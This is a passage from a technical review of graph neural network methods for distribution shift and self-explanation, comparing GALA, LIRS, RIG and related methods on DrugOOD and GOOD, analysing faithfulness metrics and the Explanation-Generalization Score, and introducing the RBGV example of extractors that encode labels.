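The paper that introduced GALA also compared 14 methods on eight datasets: the six from DrugOOD, the coloured digits and the sentences of Graph-SST2. The table gives each method's average rank over all eight (1 is best) and its mean AUC over the six DrugOOD datasets, calculated from the published scores.

| Method | Average rank | Mean AUC on DrugOOD |
|---|---|---|
| GALA | 1.00 | 72.8 |
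| V-REx | 5.25 | 70.9 |
| CAL | 5.38 | 70.4 |
| CIGA | 5.88 | 70.8 |
| IRM | 6.13 | 70.7 |
| Ordinary training | 6.50 | 70.5 |
| Ordinary training with an extractor | 7.13 | 69.5 |
| GIL | 8.00 | 68.9 |
| GSAT | 8.63 | 69.8 |
| MoleOOD | 10.0 | 65.2 |
| GREA | 10.1 | 67.3 |
| DisC | 12.4 | 55.7 |

CAL (causal attention learning), a 2022 method, uses attention weights to divide a graph into causal and shortcut features. It trains the shortcut features to favor no label, and combines the causal features of one graph with the shortcut features of others.

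GSAT, GIL, GREA, MoleOOD and DisC all rank below ordinary training. V-REx, CAL and CIGA rank slightly above it, but their mean AUC on DrugOOD is within half a point of ordinary training's. V-REx's rank is also weak evidence about invariance, because Chen and colleagues divided the training data at random instead of using DrugOOD's environment labels. Wu and colleagues also divided the training data at random when they tested IRM. Random groups have no real differences for V-REx or IRM to detect.

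Adding an extractor to an ordinary GNN lowered the mean AUC by about one point. CIGA and GALA use the same kind of extractor, so their additional objectives more than make up for that loss.

GALA ranked first on every dataset. The next table shows its gains on DrugOOD. The last column is the standard error of the gain, calculated from the reported variation over five runs. It indicates how much the gain would typically change if we repeated the runs with new random seeds.

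| Dataset | Ordinary training | GALA | Oracle | GALA's gain | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EC50, assay | 76.42 | 77.56 | 84.77 | 1.14 | 1.5 |
| EC50, scaffold | 64.56 | 66.28 | 82.66 | 1.72 | 0.6 |
| EC50, size | 61.61 | 64.25 | 84.53 | 2.64 | 0.9 |
| Ki, assay | 74.61 | 77.92 | 91.08 | 3.31 | 1.5 |
| Ki, scaffold | 69.38 | 73.17 | 88.58 | 3.79 | 0.8 |
| Ki, size | 76.63 | 77.40 | 92.50 | 0.77 | 1.1 |

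Four of the six gains are more than twice their standard error, and the other two could easily be due to chance. The case for GALA is that it improved results in all six comparisons. Its lead over the next-best method is smaller, between 0.15 and 2.67 points.

As with the two-piece graphs, the oracle is a GNN trained without the distribution shift. For molecules, this presumably means a random split, in which training and test molecules share assays, scaffolds and sizes. On EC50-scaffold, GALA closes about a tenth of the gap between ordinary training and the oracle. But the oracle can use more than the cause. After a random split, many test molecules closely resemble training molecules, and the oracle can benefit from this, as the simple ligand search of Graber and colleagues did on PDBbind. Some of the gap may therefore be impossible to close for any method that relies on stable causes.

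The gap is much larger on the coloured digits, where GALA beat ordinary training by 47 points. The test data there reverse the colour shortcut, so ordinary training scores far below guessing. On DrugOOD, ordinary training stays well above the 50 that guessing would score, which means much of what it learned still holds for the test molecules. The published average over all eight datasets is 73.64 for GALA and 65.79 for ordinary training, and about three quarters of that difference comes from the digits.

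### LIRS learns the shortcut first

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Graph Invariance by Harnessing Spuriosity*, observe that many invariant methods perform about as well as ordinary training, and suggest that these methods learn too few of the stable features. If a molecule has three functional groups that each predict the label, a method that searches for an invariant subgraph can stop after finding one. It will then fail on a molecule that contains only the other two.

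To test this, the researchers who proposed LIRS attached three motifs to each base, trained several methods, and then removed two of the motifs from graphs that each model had classified correctly. If a model has learned to use all three motifs, its prediction should hardly change. They measured how far the changes in predicted probability were from zero. At two levels of bias, the distance was 0.32 and 0.36 for IRM but 0.15 and 0.16 for LIRS. A model that ignored the motifs and used the base would also pass this test, so they checked accuracy as well, and LIRS had the highest at every level of bias.

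LIRS learns the spurious features first and then tries to remove them from what ordinary training has learned. It begins with an objective that needs no labels, which makes the vector of each node as informative as possible about the vector of the whole graph. According to Yao and colleagues, the result mainly describes the background, unless the causal subgraph is large. To strengthen this tendency, LIRS rewards the information in background nodes and penalizes the information in causal ones:

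$$\max \; \frac{1}{|G|}\Big(\sum_{v \in G_s} I(h_v; h_G) - \sum_{v \in G_c} I(h_v; h_G)\Big)$$

Here $h_v$ is the vector of node $v$, $h_G$ is the vector of the graph, and $|G|$ is the number of nodes. The true $G_c$ is unknown, so LIRS uses GSAT's rationale as an estimate. For each graph, it checks whether removing the rationale lowers the predicted probability of the correct label by more than a set amount. If not, LIRS leaves out the penalty for that graph.

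LIRS then sorts the graphs of each class into clusters with similar backgrounds. It trains the final GNN with the usual classification loss and an additional loss based on the clusters, in which graphs with unusual backgrounds count for more. Yao and colleagues prove that this removes the spurious features for some number of clusters and some choice of weights, but their proof gives no way to choose these values. If GSAT mistakenly selects the shortcut, and removing it changes the prediction, LIRS also treats the shortcut as the cause.

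Yao and colleagues tested LIRS on GOOD-Motif, GOOD-HIV and two other molecule datasets, BACE (inhibitors of an enzyme) and BBBP (whether a compound crosses the blood–brain barrier). They did not use DrugOOD. The table gives accuracy for GOOD-Motif and AUC for the rest, averaged over four runs.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best other method | LIRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD-Motif, base | 68.66 | 73.64 | 75.51 |
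| GOOD-Motif, size | 51.74 | 60.23 | 74.95 |
| GOOD-HIV, scaffold | 69.58 | 72.24 | 72.82 |
| GOOD-HIV, size | 59.94 | 64.19 | 66.64 |
| BACE, scaffold | 75.11 | 80.37 | 81.91 |
| BACE, size | 83.60 | 86.41 | 88.77 |
| BBBP, scaffold | 68.10 | 70.79 | 71.04 |
| BBBP, size | 78.29 | 81.03 | 82.19 |

LIRS has the highest average on all eight. On the real molecules, it beats ordinary training by about three to seven points, but it beats the next-best method by only 0.25 to 2.45. The runner-up is often EQuAD, an earlier method that also learns spurious features first. This indirect approach looks promising because both methods do well, although other approaches come close. On BACE's scaffold split, for example, the runner-up is FLAG, which only perturbs the node features during training and does not look for a causal subgraph.

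The LIRS paper claims leads of 12.51% and 25.50% over the second-best method on GOOD-Motif. These figures are relative improvements over EQuAD, which was not second in either case. LIRS leads the runners-up by 1.87 and 14.72 percentage points. The larger gain is real, even with a variation of nearly eight points between runs, but it is weak evidence about how well LIRS removes shortcuts. Yao and colleagues note that each background occurs almost equally often with every label, so there is hardly any shortcut to remove.

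Their table also supports the 2023 result for older methods. On the scaffold split of GOOD-HIV, ordinary training scored higher than DIR, DisC, CAL, GREA, GSAT and CIGA.

### RIG and shared information

The newest method tested on DrugOOD is RIG (Redundancy-guided Invariant Graph learning), from December 2025. Halder, Dissanayake and Dutta (2025), in *Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information*, divide the information that the causal part $C$ and the spurious part $S$ give about the label into four amounts:

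$$I(Y; C, S) = \mathrm{Uni}(Y{:}C \mid S) + \mathrm{Uni}(Y{:}S \mid C) + \mathrm{Red}(Y{:}C, S) + \mathrm{Syn}(Y{:}C, S)$$

The two unique terms measure what only one of the parts reveals. The redundancy, Red, is what either part reveals by itself, and the synergy, Syn, is what we learn only by seeing both. For the invented nitro compounds with a carbon chain or a chloride ion, the amounts in bits are:

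| Information about the label | Nitro group and carbon chain | Nitro group and chloride ion |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the nitro group | 0.47 | 0 |
| Only in the shortcut | 0 | 0.18 |
| Shared | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Only from both together | 0 | 0.12 |

CIGAv2 rewards all the information that the remainder holds about the label. Halder and colleagues argue that this is a mistake, because the reward includes unique information, which a FIIF shortcut such as the chain does not have. A high reward can then mean that part of the cause has ended up in the remainder. RIG rewards only the shared amount and maximizes

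$$I(Y; \hat{G}_c) + \mathrm{Red}(Y{:}\hat{G}_c, \hat{G}_s)$$

where $\hat{G}_c$ is the rationale and $\hat{G}_s$ the remainder. It also keeps GALA's comparison of rationales across the assistant's right and wrong predictions.

In the chain example, the objective is 1.53 when the rationale is the nitro group, 1.06 when it is the chain, and 1 when it contains both. The redundancy term thus discourages the extractor from putting everything into the rationale. In the chloride ion example, the values are 1.06 for the nitro group, 1.24 for the ion, and 0.83 for both. The shared information is the same whichever piece we call the rationale, so it cannot be used to tell which piece is the cause. With a strong PIIF shortcut, RIG depends on GALA's comparison to identify the cause.

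Redundancy is hard to compute, so RIG estimates a lower bound during training:

1. Train the extractor and classifier in the ordinary way for a few epochs.
2. Freeze the extractor. Train one encoder on the rationale and another on the remainder so that their outputs match and the output from the remainder predicts the label. Only shared information can satisfy both demands.
3. Freeze these encoders and train the extractor and classifier on the full objective, then alternate between steps 2 and 3.

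The table compares RIG's DrugOOD scores with those of the best other method in the same paper. It also gives the scores for ordinary training from both papers.

| Dataset | Ordinary training, Chen and colleagues | Ordinary training, Halder and colleagues | Best other method | RIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EC50, assay | 76.42 | 69.34 | 76.45 | 76.78 |
| EC50, scaffold | 64.56 | 62.12 | 66.10 | 67.20 |
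| EC50, size | 61.61 | 62.39 | 64.05 | 64.20 |
| Ki, assay | 74.61 | 73.72 | 77.81 | 78.42 |
| Ki, scaffold | 69.38 | 68.31 | 73.81 | 74.16 |
| Ki, size | 76.63 | 73.84 | 76.80 | 76.53 |

RIG's margin over its best rival ranges from −0.27 to 1.10 points, while its scores vary by 0.9 to 1.8 points between runs. The margin is larger than that variation only on EC50-scaffold. On the coloured digits, RIG and GALA score almost the same, at 69.00% and 68.95%. Leaving out the step that estimates redundancy lowered accuracy on two-piece graphs from 77.82% to 77.00%, a drop that is again smaller than the variation between runs. The evidence so far does not show that shared information adds much to GALA. Halder and colleagues acknowledge that RIG is not better on every dataset and suggest that the rough estimate of redundancy may be responsible.

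The two columns for ordinary training differ by seven points on EC50-assay, more than any invariant method gains over ordinary training in the 2023 comparison. RIG beats the lower score by 7.44 points and the higher one by 0.36. Both groups used the same type of GNN, so the seven-point difference probably comes from details of training.

The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. GSAT's average over the six datasets barely changed, from 69.8 in 2023 to 70.3 in the new runs, but the average for ordinary training fell from 70.5 to 68.3. GSAT therefore went from slightly worse than ordinary training to two points better. GALA's average was also stable, at 72.8 and 72.4, and was higher than both averages for ordinary training. This is the best support for GALA on real molecules, though the new runs followed the original code and are not a fully independent replication.

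### Choosing a model under shift

Every method in these comparisons produces many candidate models, because training can stop at different points and each method's settings can vary. Researchers keep the candidate that does best on validation data. As with the two-piece graphs, this choice can itself favor a model that relies less on a shortcut.

The coloured digits are an extreme case because Chen and colleagues used a validation set in which colour is reversed exactly as in the test data. Selection therefore strongly favoured models that ignore colour. A validation set like the training data would favour a model that follows colour, the stronger clue there. Selection can only pick from the models that training produces, and the other methods had the same validation set, so this does not explain GALA's lead over them. But a user who does not know that colour will reverse could not choose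 a model in this way.

GOOD-Motif's validation set reveals less about its test set, since the validation graphs have stars as bases and the test graphs have paths. A chemist could do something similar by setting aside a few scaffolds for validation. On DrugOOD this takes a lot of data. The EC50-scaffold dataset has 2,743 molecules for training and 2,723 for validation, and a user who cared only about accuracy might prefer to train on both sets.

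Tuning was also uneven. Chen and colleagues ran GSAT and GREA with fixed settings, but tried seven penalty weights for CIGA and GALA. For GALA they also tried two kinds of assistant and two ways of sorting its predictions. They chose a penalty weight for IRM and used the same one for V-REx. Trying more settings gives more chances to find one that suits the validation data. However, they report that changing the penalty weight made little difference for GREA.

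Halder and colleagues also selected models on validation data. For the settings of RIG and GALA, however, they write that they report the best performance obtained, which doesn't make clear whether they compared the settings on validation or test data. If they used test data, the scores are too high, and because the margins are below one point, this could change the ranking of the methods.

### When the label belongs to a node

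All the methods above assume that a single subgraph of each graph determines the graph's label. In node classification, there is one large graph and every node has its own label, such as the topic of each paper in a citation network. Chen and colleagues hold that their results also apply to node classification. A common approach is to treat each node's neighbourhood, called its ego-graph, as the invariant subgraph.

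Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CGRL* that this is often too coarse. A molecule is a separate object whose functional groups have clear boundaries, but the neighbourhoods of nodes overlap, and each node's vector contains messages from neighbours of its own class and of others. The same link can therefore help classify one node and mislead the model about another. Keeping or discarding whole neighbourhoods cannot separate these effects, and enforcing invariance everywhere may remove local structure that the model needs. Lu and colleagues instead divide each node's vector into a component shared with its class and one that reflects interference from other classes. Training makes nodes of the same class more alike and pushes different classes apart.

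They support the argument with an experiment on Cora, a citation network. When the data shifted from training nodes with many links to nodes with few, the mutual information between the node vectors and the labels fluctuated throughout training, whereas it settled without the shift. This happened in an ordinary GNN and in CaNet, a causal method for nodes. The fluctuation shows that the vectors were unstable, but not that a coarse choice of subgraph caused the instability, since an ordinary GNN selects no subgraph.

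The objection does not affect the results on molecules, and Lu and colleagues accept that an invariant subgraph is a natural idea for graph-level tasks. But it makes success on DrugOOD a poor guide to node-level tasks, where the cause may not be a subgraph that a method could extract and show.

### Scores for predictions, not for rationales

DrugOOD and GOOD score only a model's predictions, not its rationales. DrugOOD doesn't label which atoms make a molecule active, so a method can rank first while highlighting the wrong part of every molecule. GALA's gain of 1.72 points on EC50-scaffold therefore doesn't show whether its rationales improved.

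The way these models use their extractor makes the rationales even harder to judge. On DrugOOD, Chen and colleagues kept the low-scoring edges and used the scores only to strengthen or weaken the messages, because this made training more stable. The classifier can therefore receive information from bonds that the rationale leaves out. On the coloured digits, the extractor keeps 80% of the edges, so the rationale covers most of the image.

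In a rare check on synthetic graphs, Halder and colleagues trained RIG and GALA on graphs made of a motif and a base, with a strong shortcut, then measured how well the rationale and the remainder each predicted the label. RIG's rationale reached 78.23% accuracy and GALA's 76.30%. RIG's remainder also reached 56.77%, while GALA's scored 33.33%, the same as guessing. Since the bases in the test graphs are unrelated to the label, RIG's remainder must contain information from the motif. RIG was therefore slightly more accurate but separated cause from background less cleanly than GALA, which the accuracy of its predictions could not show.

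## Finding the right subgraph is not enough: the Motif2 experiments

A self-explaining GNN can select exactly the causal subgraph and still let the rest of the graph affect its prediction. In 2025, Azzolin and colleagues proved that such a model is not invariant. They also traced how the excluded part of the graph affects predictions in GSAT, CIGA and LECI. They built on a 2023 study by Christiansen and colleagues, in which some popular models seemed more faithful to random subgraphs than to their own rationales.

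LECI (label and environment causal independence), a 2023 method by Gui and colleagues, uses environment labels and adversarial training. Its extractor learns to choose a rationale that does not reveal the environment and to leave a remainder that does not reveal the label.

Many of the experiments use Motif2, a dataset of 24,000 graphs with the same motifs and training bases as Spurious-Motif. In the shifted test set, the base is always a Dorogovtsev–Mendes graph, a kind of random network that does not occur in training.

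### Sufficiency, necessity and faithfulness

A rationale $R$ is *strictly sufficient* if no change to the remainder changes the model's output, and *strictly necessary* if every change to the rationale does. Nobody can try every change, so Azzolin and colleagues measure the average effect of a sample:

$$\mathrm{Suf}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_R}\big[d(G, G')\big], \qquad \mathrm{Nec}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_{\bar R}}\big[d(G, G')\big]$$

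The distribution $p_R$ generates graphs that keep the rationale and change the remainder $\bar R$, while $p_{\bar R}$ does the reverse. The distance $d(G, G')$ measures how far the predicted probabilities move when $G'$ replaces $G$. A good rationale has a low Suf and a high Nec. To make higher values better for both, Azzolin and colleagues convert them and take the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two:

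$$s = e^{-\mathrm{Suf}}, \qquad n = 1 - e^{-\mathrm{Nec}}, \qquad \mathrm{Faith} = \frac{2sn}{s + n}$$

A model that always gives the same output has perfect sufficiency ($s = 1$) but no necessity ($n = 0$), so its Faith is 0. In the experiments, $d$ is the sum of the absolute changes over all labels. This sum cannot exceed 2, so $n$ cannot exceed 0.86 and Faith cannot exceed 0.93.

In a toy example, a model's extractor always selects the motif. The model gives the label "house" a probability of 0.95 when the house is attached to a tree, its usual base, and 0.65 when it is attached to any other base. If the house on the tree loses an edge, the probability falls to 0.35.

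To measure sufficiency, we replace the tree with the base of a randomly chosen graph. In a third of cases the new base is also a tree and nothing changes. Otherwise the probability of "house" falls by 0.3 and the combined probability of the other labels rises by 0.3, so the distance is 0.6. The average over all replacements is 0.4. To measure necessity, we delete one edge of the house. The probability of "house" then falls by 0.6, and the distance is 1.2. The table compares this model with one that responds to the house in the same way but ignores the base.

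| Toy model | Suf | $s$ | Nec | $n$ | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected by the base | 0.4 | 0.67 | 1.2 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Ignores the base | 0 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

Both models have the same, perfectly plausible rationale, and both classify every intact house correctly. Neither plausibility nor accuracy can tell them apart.

### Why a correct rationale does not guarantee invariance

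Suppose a rationale contains exactly the structure that stays the same across environments. If it is not strictly sufficient, some change to the rest of the graph alters the prediction. Because the rest of the graph differs between environments, the prediction can differ too.

This argument sets a very high standard for invariance. A model fails if any possible change to the remainder alters its predicted probabilities, even if the change occurs in no real environment or leaves the predicted label the same. The toy model that reacts to the base is therefore not invariant, although it makes no errors on intact motifs.

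Azzolin and colleagues also derive a bound on how much the average probability of the correct label can differ between the training environment and a new one:

$$\Big|\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[P(y \mid G)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[P(y \mid G)]\Big| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{R^*}\big[k_1 \lambda_{\text{topo}} + k_2 \lambda_{\text{feat}} + \lambda_{\text{suff}}\big]$$

$R^*$ is the true causal subgraph. $\lambda_{\text{topo}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{feat}}$ measure how far the rationale's edges and node features are from those of $R^*$, and $\lambda_{\text{suff}}$ is Suf, calculated from the probability of the label alone. Each $\lambda$ is a sum over the two environments. The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ limit how much the prediction can change for a given change in edges or features.

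Suppose that each motif in the toy example occurs with its own partner base in 90% of its training graphs, and that motifs and bases are paired at random in the new environment. The average probability of the correct label is then 0.92 in training and 0.75 in the new environment, a difference of 0.17. The rationale is perfect, so the first two terms of the bound are zero. The sufficiency term is 0.19 for training plus 0.13 for the new environment, or 0.32. The whole bound therefore comes from information outside the rationale that reaches the prediction.

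The proof also assumes that the model's average prediction over replaced remainders is the same in both environments. This is true in the toy example, where the same three bases are equally common in both, but may not be true in Motif2. A model could give the correct label a probability of 0.95 on every training base and 0.5 on every new one. Swapping bases within either group would change nothing, so the bound would be zero, although the actual difference is 0.45. To detect this difference, we would have to swap bases between the two groups.

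### Four routes around the rationale

In an ordinary GNN, a strictly faithful explanation may be useless. If the GNN gives a different output for every different graph, every edge affects the prediction at least slightly, so only the whole graph is a strictly faithful explanation. A self-explaining GNN could do better if its classifier received only the rationale and its extractor kept choosing the same rationale when the rest of the graph changed. Azzolin and colleagues identify four design choices that let other information reach the classifier, and a remedy for each. The table shows which remedies they say each method uses. "Optional" means versions with and without the remedy exist.

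| Route | Remedy | GSAT | CIGA | LECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded edges keep a score above zero | hard scores (HS) | no | keeps the top-scoring edges | no |
| The final pooling includes all nodes | explanation readout (ER) | no | yes | no |
| The classifier receives node vectors that the extractor has already mixed | content features (CF) | yes | optional | yes |
| Distant nodes exchange information directly | local aggregations (LA) | optional | optional | optional |

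Soft scores weaken the messages from the remainder without stopping them. In GSAT, irrelevant edges typically keep a score near 0.7, so most of each message still gets through. Hard scores set these messages to exactly zero.

Even with hard scores, the nodes outside the rationale stay in the graph, and they count toward the average when the GNN pools all node vectors equally. In a 25-node graph with a five-node house, they contribute 80% of the average. The ER remedy multiplies each node's vector by the average score of its edges before pooling. If the scores are 1 in the house and 0.7 elsewhere, the other nodes' share falls only to 74%, so this remedy works much better with hard scores.

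As in GREA, CIGA's classifier can receive node vectors computed on the whole graph, so the vector of a node in the house already contains information about the tree. CF gives the classifier the original node features instead. The last route is the virtual node in some GNNs, an extra node connected to all others that passes information between any two nodes in two steps. LA removes it.

Azzolin and colleagues added the missing remedies and retrained the models. The table gives test accuracy under shift, followed by Faith, both in percent. The coloured-digit dataset used here has ten classes, with five colours in training and two new colours in the test. "All" means all the remedies tested for that method, and Motif2 did not need LA.

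| Model | Motif2 | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|
| LECI | 85 / 58 | 26 / 48 |
| LECI with ER | 86 / 59 | 58 / 58 |
| LECI with HS | 86 / 57 | 34 / 57 |
| LECI with all | 79 / 55 | 75 / 61 |
| CIGA | 46 / 38 | 23 / 36 |
| CIGA with ER | 45 / 54 | 23 / 43 |
| CIGA with CF | 53 / 49 | 13 / 49 |
| CIGA with all | 47 / 39 | 23 / 50 |
| GSAT | 75 / 58 | 25 / 48 |
| GSAT with ER | 59 / 60 | 30 / 48 |
| GSAT with HS | 86 / 42 | 14 / 44 |
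| GSAT with all | 64 / 47 | 17 / 51 |

LECI's results on the digits are the best evidence that blocking these routes can help a model generalize. Its accuracy rose from 26% to 75%, far more than the variation between runs, and its Faith rose too. Azzolin and colleagues list CIGA as already having ER, but adding ER still raised its Faith on Motif2 from 38 to 54, so the original version seems to block the route only partly.

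Faith and accuracy often moved in different directions. With ER, GSAT's accuracy on Motif2 fell by 16 points while its Faith rose slightly. Azzolin and colleagues expect this when the rationale is wrong, because a model that depends more on a bad rationale should predict worse. The rationales of GSAT and CIGA did overlap poorly with the planted motifs, scoring about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. But this does not explain why HS raised GSAT's accuracy by 11 points and lowered its Faith by 16.

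Hard scores are also difficult to train because exact zeros provide little gradient signal. In a separate experiment on Motif2 with no shift and different settings, HS reduced GSAT's accuracy from 92% to 53%. For RAGE, another self-explaining GNN, HS raised Faith from 33 to 46 on two datasets with no loss of accuracy.

On two real datasets, molecules split by assay and sentences split by length, the remedies mostly lowered Faith. LECI and GSAT gave nearly every edge the same score, so they had not found a small rationale to begin with. LECI scored 71 on the molecules and 83 on the sentences, compared with 69.7 and 79.7 for an ordinary GNN. If the label depends on the whole graph, forcing the model to rely on part of it removes useful information.

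A different design may help when only part of the evidence is a subgraph. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* adds a linear classifier to a self-explaining GNN, so that the GNN can learn the motif while the classifier learns a simple rule about node features. On a synthetic task that combines the two, this raised a faithfulness measure almost tenfold in some cases. On GOOD-Motif, where the label depends only on the motif, it made no clear difference.

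None of the four remedies makes the extractor stable. Although the classifier sees only the rationale, a change to the tree can still change the prediction if it leads the extractor to choose a different rationale. EST, a faithfulness metric from 2026, addresses the extreme case in which the choice of rationale itself encodes the label.

### Does faithfulness predict generalization?

To test the link between rationales and generalization, Azzolin and colleagues trained LECI, CIGA and GSAT on three synthetic datasets. For each of the nine model-dataset combinations, they added Faith to plausibility (the overlap between the rationale and the planted motif). They then compared this sum with the drop in the correct label's average probability under shift. The correlation was −0.83 (p = 0.01), so models with better rationales tended to have smaller drops. Using the drop in accuracy instead gave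 a correlation of −0.74 (p = 0.02).

Both results agree with the bound, but there are only nine points from three methods, and they are not independent. Only LECI had a small drop, on Motif2 and on GOOD-Motif's base split, and these two cases also scored best on both plausibility and sufficiency. Much of the correlation may therefore reflect one good method. Because the score is a sum, the correlation also cannot show how much faithfulness adds to plausibility.

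The separate scores are more informative about that question. CIGA's rationales tended to be more plausible than GSAT's but less sufficient, and the two methods had similar drops. We should expect this if finding the right subgraph is not enough, though two methods are too few to establish it.

### When the measures disagree

All of these results depend on how we measure faithfulness. Azzolin and colleagues show that seven existing metrics fit the formulas for Suf and Nec but differ in the changes they allow and in how they measure the effect, so the same rationale can score well on one and badly on another. In the toy example, replacing the tree revealed that the model's output depends on the base. The rationale would have looked perfectly sufficient if we had only deleted a few of the tree's edges and the model had still recognized a tree, or if we had counted only changes in the predicted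 label.

The same thing happens with trained models on Motif2. The table gives the converted sufficiency score $s$ in percent. For "Replacement", Azzolin and colleagues replaced the remainder with that of another graph and also deleted random edges. For "Deletion", they only deleted edges.

| Model | Familiar bases, replacement | Familiar bases, deletion | New bases, replacement | New bases, deletion |
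|---|---|---|---|---|
| LECI | 81 | 82 | 83 | 88 |
| GSAT | 78 | 84 | 76 | 79 |
| CIGA | 65 | 73 | 85 | 86 |

LECI, GSAT and CIGA each rank first in at least one column. Most of the differences at the top are no larger than the variation between runs, so the exact order means little. CIGA's rise from 65 to 85 is harder to attribute to that variation. On the new bases, CIGA classified only 46% of graphs correctly, and its Faith of 38 implies a necessity of roughly 25, about half that of the others. This is probably because its predictions there react little to any change, in the rationale or outside it, in which case high sufficiency alone would be misleading. On the coloured digits, the order was the same in all four tests, so the ranking does not always depend on the choice of changes.

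Necessity metrics have a further problem, because several of them cannot tell whether a rationale contains irrelevant edges. Suppose that one rationale consists of the six edges of a house, and another also includes six edges of the tree that do not affect the prediction. A metric that deletes the whole rationale destroys the house in both cases and gives both the same score. RFid+ (robust fidelity plus) instead deletes each edge of the rationale with a fixed probability, such as 0.3. The chance of removing at least one edge of the house is then

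$$1 - 0.7^6 \approx 0.88$$

however many irrelevant edges the rationale contains. Azzolin and colleagues delete a fixed number of edges instead. With one deletion, the chance of hitting the house is 6/6 for the small rationale and 6/12 for the large one. In the toy model, this lowers $n$ from 0.70 to 0.45.

The number of deletions must not depend on the size of the individual graph either. If a rationale has two edges and only one matters, we might delete a number of its edges equal to 10% of the graph's edge count. In a 10-edge graph, we delete one edge, which is the relevant one half the time. In a 20-edge graph, we delete both, so the same rationale looks more necessary just because its graph is larger. Azzolin and colleagues therefore base the number on the average graph size in the dataset.

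They compared the two metrics on GSAT's rationales for Motif2, keeping either the top 30% or the top 90% of edges:

| Metric | Top 30% | Top 90% |
|---|---|---|
| RFid+ | 18 | 21 |
| Proposed necessity | 54 | 34 |

RFid+ scores the two rationales almost the same, while the proposed metric clearly rates the smaller one better. In this test, the proposed metric deleted about 30% of an average graph's edges, removing nearly all of the small rationale but only a third of the large one. The gap therefore partly reflects how much of each rationale was left. It shows that the metric penalizes size, but not that the smaller rationale contained the right edges.

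### Judging explanations by how well a new model generalizes

A more recent proposal uses generalization to judge the explanation. Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, argue that if an explainer has found the cause, a new GNN that concentrates on the explanation should hold up better under shift. Their test for post-hoc explainers works as follows:

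1. Train an ordinary GNN and apply the explainer to it.
2. Keep the top 30% of nodes in each graph and find the connected pattern that occurs most often among them.
3. Mark every occurrence of this pattern as important.
4. Train a new GNN with a penalty on the gradients of all other nodes, which makes its prediction less sensitive to their features.
5. Compare the two GNNs on graphs from a different distribution.

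The result is the Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS):

$$\mathrm{EGS} = \frac{A_{\text{guided}} - A_{\text{ordinary}}}{A_{\text{ordinary}}} \times 100\%$$

where $A$ is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. If guidance raises it from 0.80 to 0.84, EGS is 5%.

Zhang and colleagues used two synthetic datasets, with triangles or pentagons as motifs, and two molecular ones: a version of MUTAG and a dataset whose label depends on a fluoride and a carbonyl group. After removing molecules whose label contradicted the supposed cause, they divided each dataset into four parts by a property such as molecular weight, trained on one part and tested on the other three. They trained 11,200 models in total, covering four types of GNN, eight explainers, the known causes and an unguided baseline.

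Guiding a graph attention network with the known cause gave a positive EGS in all 32 reported tests on two properties per dataset, from 0.01% to 10.58%. The explainers did worse. On MUTAG split by weight, most had positive scores well below the known cause's, and Input × Gradient had negative scores in two of the four tests. Known causes did not always help other GNNs. The graph isomorphism network, for example, had negative scores in two tests on the fluoride and carbonyl data.

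The reported gains are probably too large, because Zhang and colleagues report the highest of the three scores for each training part. If guidance had no effect and the three differences were independent noise, the highest would be positive seven times out of eight, and all 32 tests would be positive only about 1.4% of the time. The known causes therefore probably do help, but by less than reported. None of the 11,200 models was guided by a random pattern, a comparison that would show how much of the gain comes from the penalty itself.

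On the triangle data, many explainers scored exactly zero. Their most common pattern was a path of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere in the graphs. Every node therefore counted as important, so the penalty applied to none of them and the guided GNN was the same as the ordinary one. A zero is therefore weak evidence about the original explanations. With its score of zero, an explanation that marks everything also ranks above one that marks the wrong nodes and lowers accuracy.

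EGS can help a chemist look for the cause of a property when the true cause is not known in advance. A high score suggests that the pattern contains information that holds under the tested shift, but it does not prove that the pattern is the cause, because a shortcut can hold under the same shift. If nitro compounds have a long carbon chain at every molecular weight, splitting the data by weight will not expose the chain as spurious. The new GNN may also use more than the pattern, because the penalty applies to node features and excluded edges can still affect the prediction, for example through the average degree.

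The score also does not measure faithfulness to the original GNN. If that GNN relies on the tree, an explainer that wrongly marks the house gets a higher EGS than one that correctly marks the tree. The same happens when we score explanations against the planted motif.

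## Coloured nodes: explanations that encode the answer but not the reason

An extractor can pass the correct answer to the classifier through a rationale unrelated to the question. Azzolin and colleagues demonstrated this in 2026 with a synthetic dataset called RBGV (red, blue, green, violet). Each of its 5,000 graphs contains red and blue nodes joined at random, plus one green and one violet node that have no edges. A graph is positive if it has more blue nodes than red, and negative otherwise.

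Now consider a self-explaining GNN that works like this:

| The graph has | The extractor shows | The classifier predicts |
|---|---|---|
| more blue nodes than red | the violet node | positive |
| at least as many red nodes as blue | the green node | negative |

This model classifies every graph correctly. Its explanations suggest that violet nodes make a graph positive, but every graph has a violet node. The extractor determines the label by comparing the numbers of red and blue nodes, yet it never includes those nodes in the rationale. Instead, it encodes the label by selecting one of two irrelevant nodes.

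### Why a code is not a shortcut

In Spurious-Motif, a classifier can learn something about the label from a tree alone, because trees usually come with houses. A green node alone carries no information about the label, so only the extractor's choice is informative. If half the graphs are positive, that choice provides one bit, which is enough to determine the label.

For the same reason, a new environment does not expose the problem. Even if later graphs are larger and connected differently, a violet rationale still means "positive" as long as the extractor compares the colours correctly, and the relation between rationale and label is as stable as that of a true cause. One classifier is optimal in every environment, so the model satisfies IRM's constraint. DIR's background swaps don't help either. If we pair the violet node of a positive graph with the rest of a negative one, DIR still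 treats "positive" as the correct answer, which is what the colour indicates.

The model bases its predictions on the right evidence, so its accuracy is unaffected, but it gives a false and arbitrary answer to a user who wants to learn what makes a graph positive. If we reverse the code, so that green means "positive" and violet means "negative", we get another perfectly accurate model that gives the opposite explanation for every graph.

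### What the theorem requires

Azzolin and colleagues call a set of nodes an *anchor set* if it has one node for each label and all of these nodes occur in every graph. Let $\varphi(G)$ be the true label of graph $G$, and let $z_y$ be the anchor node for label $y$. Their theorem concerns the extractor and classifier

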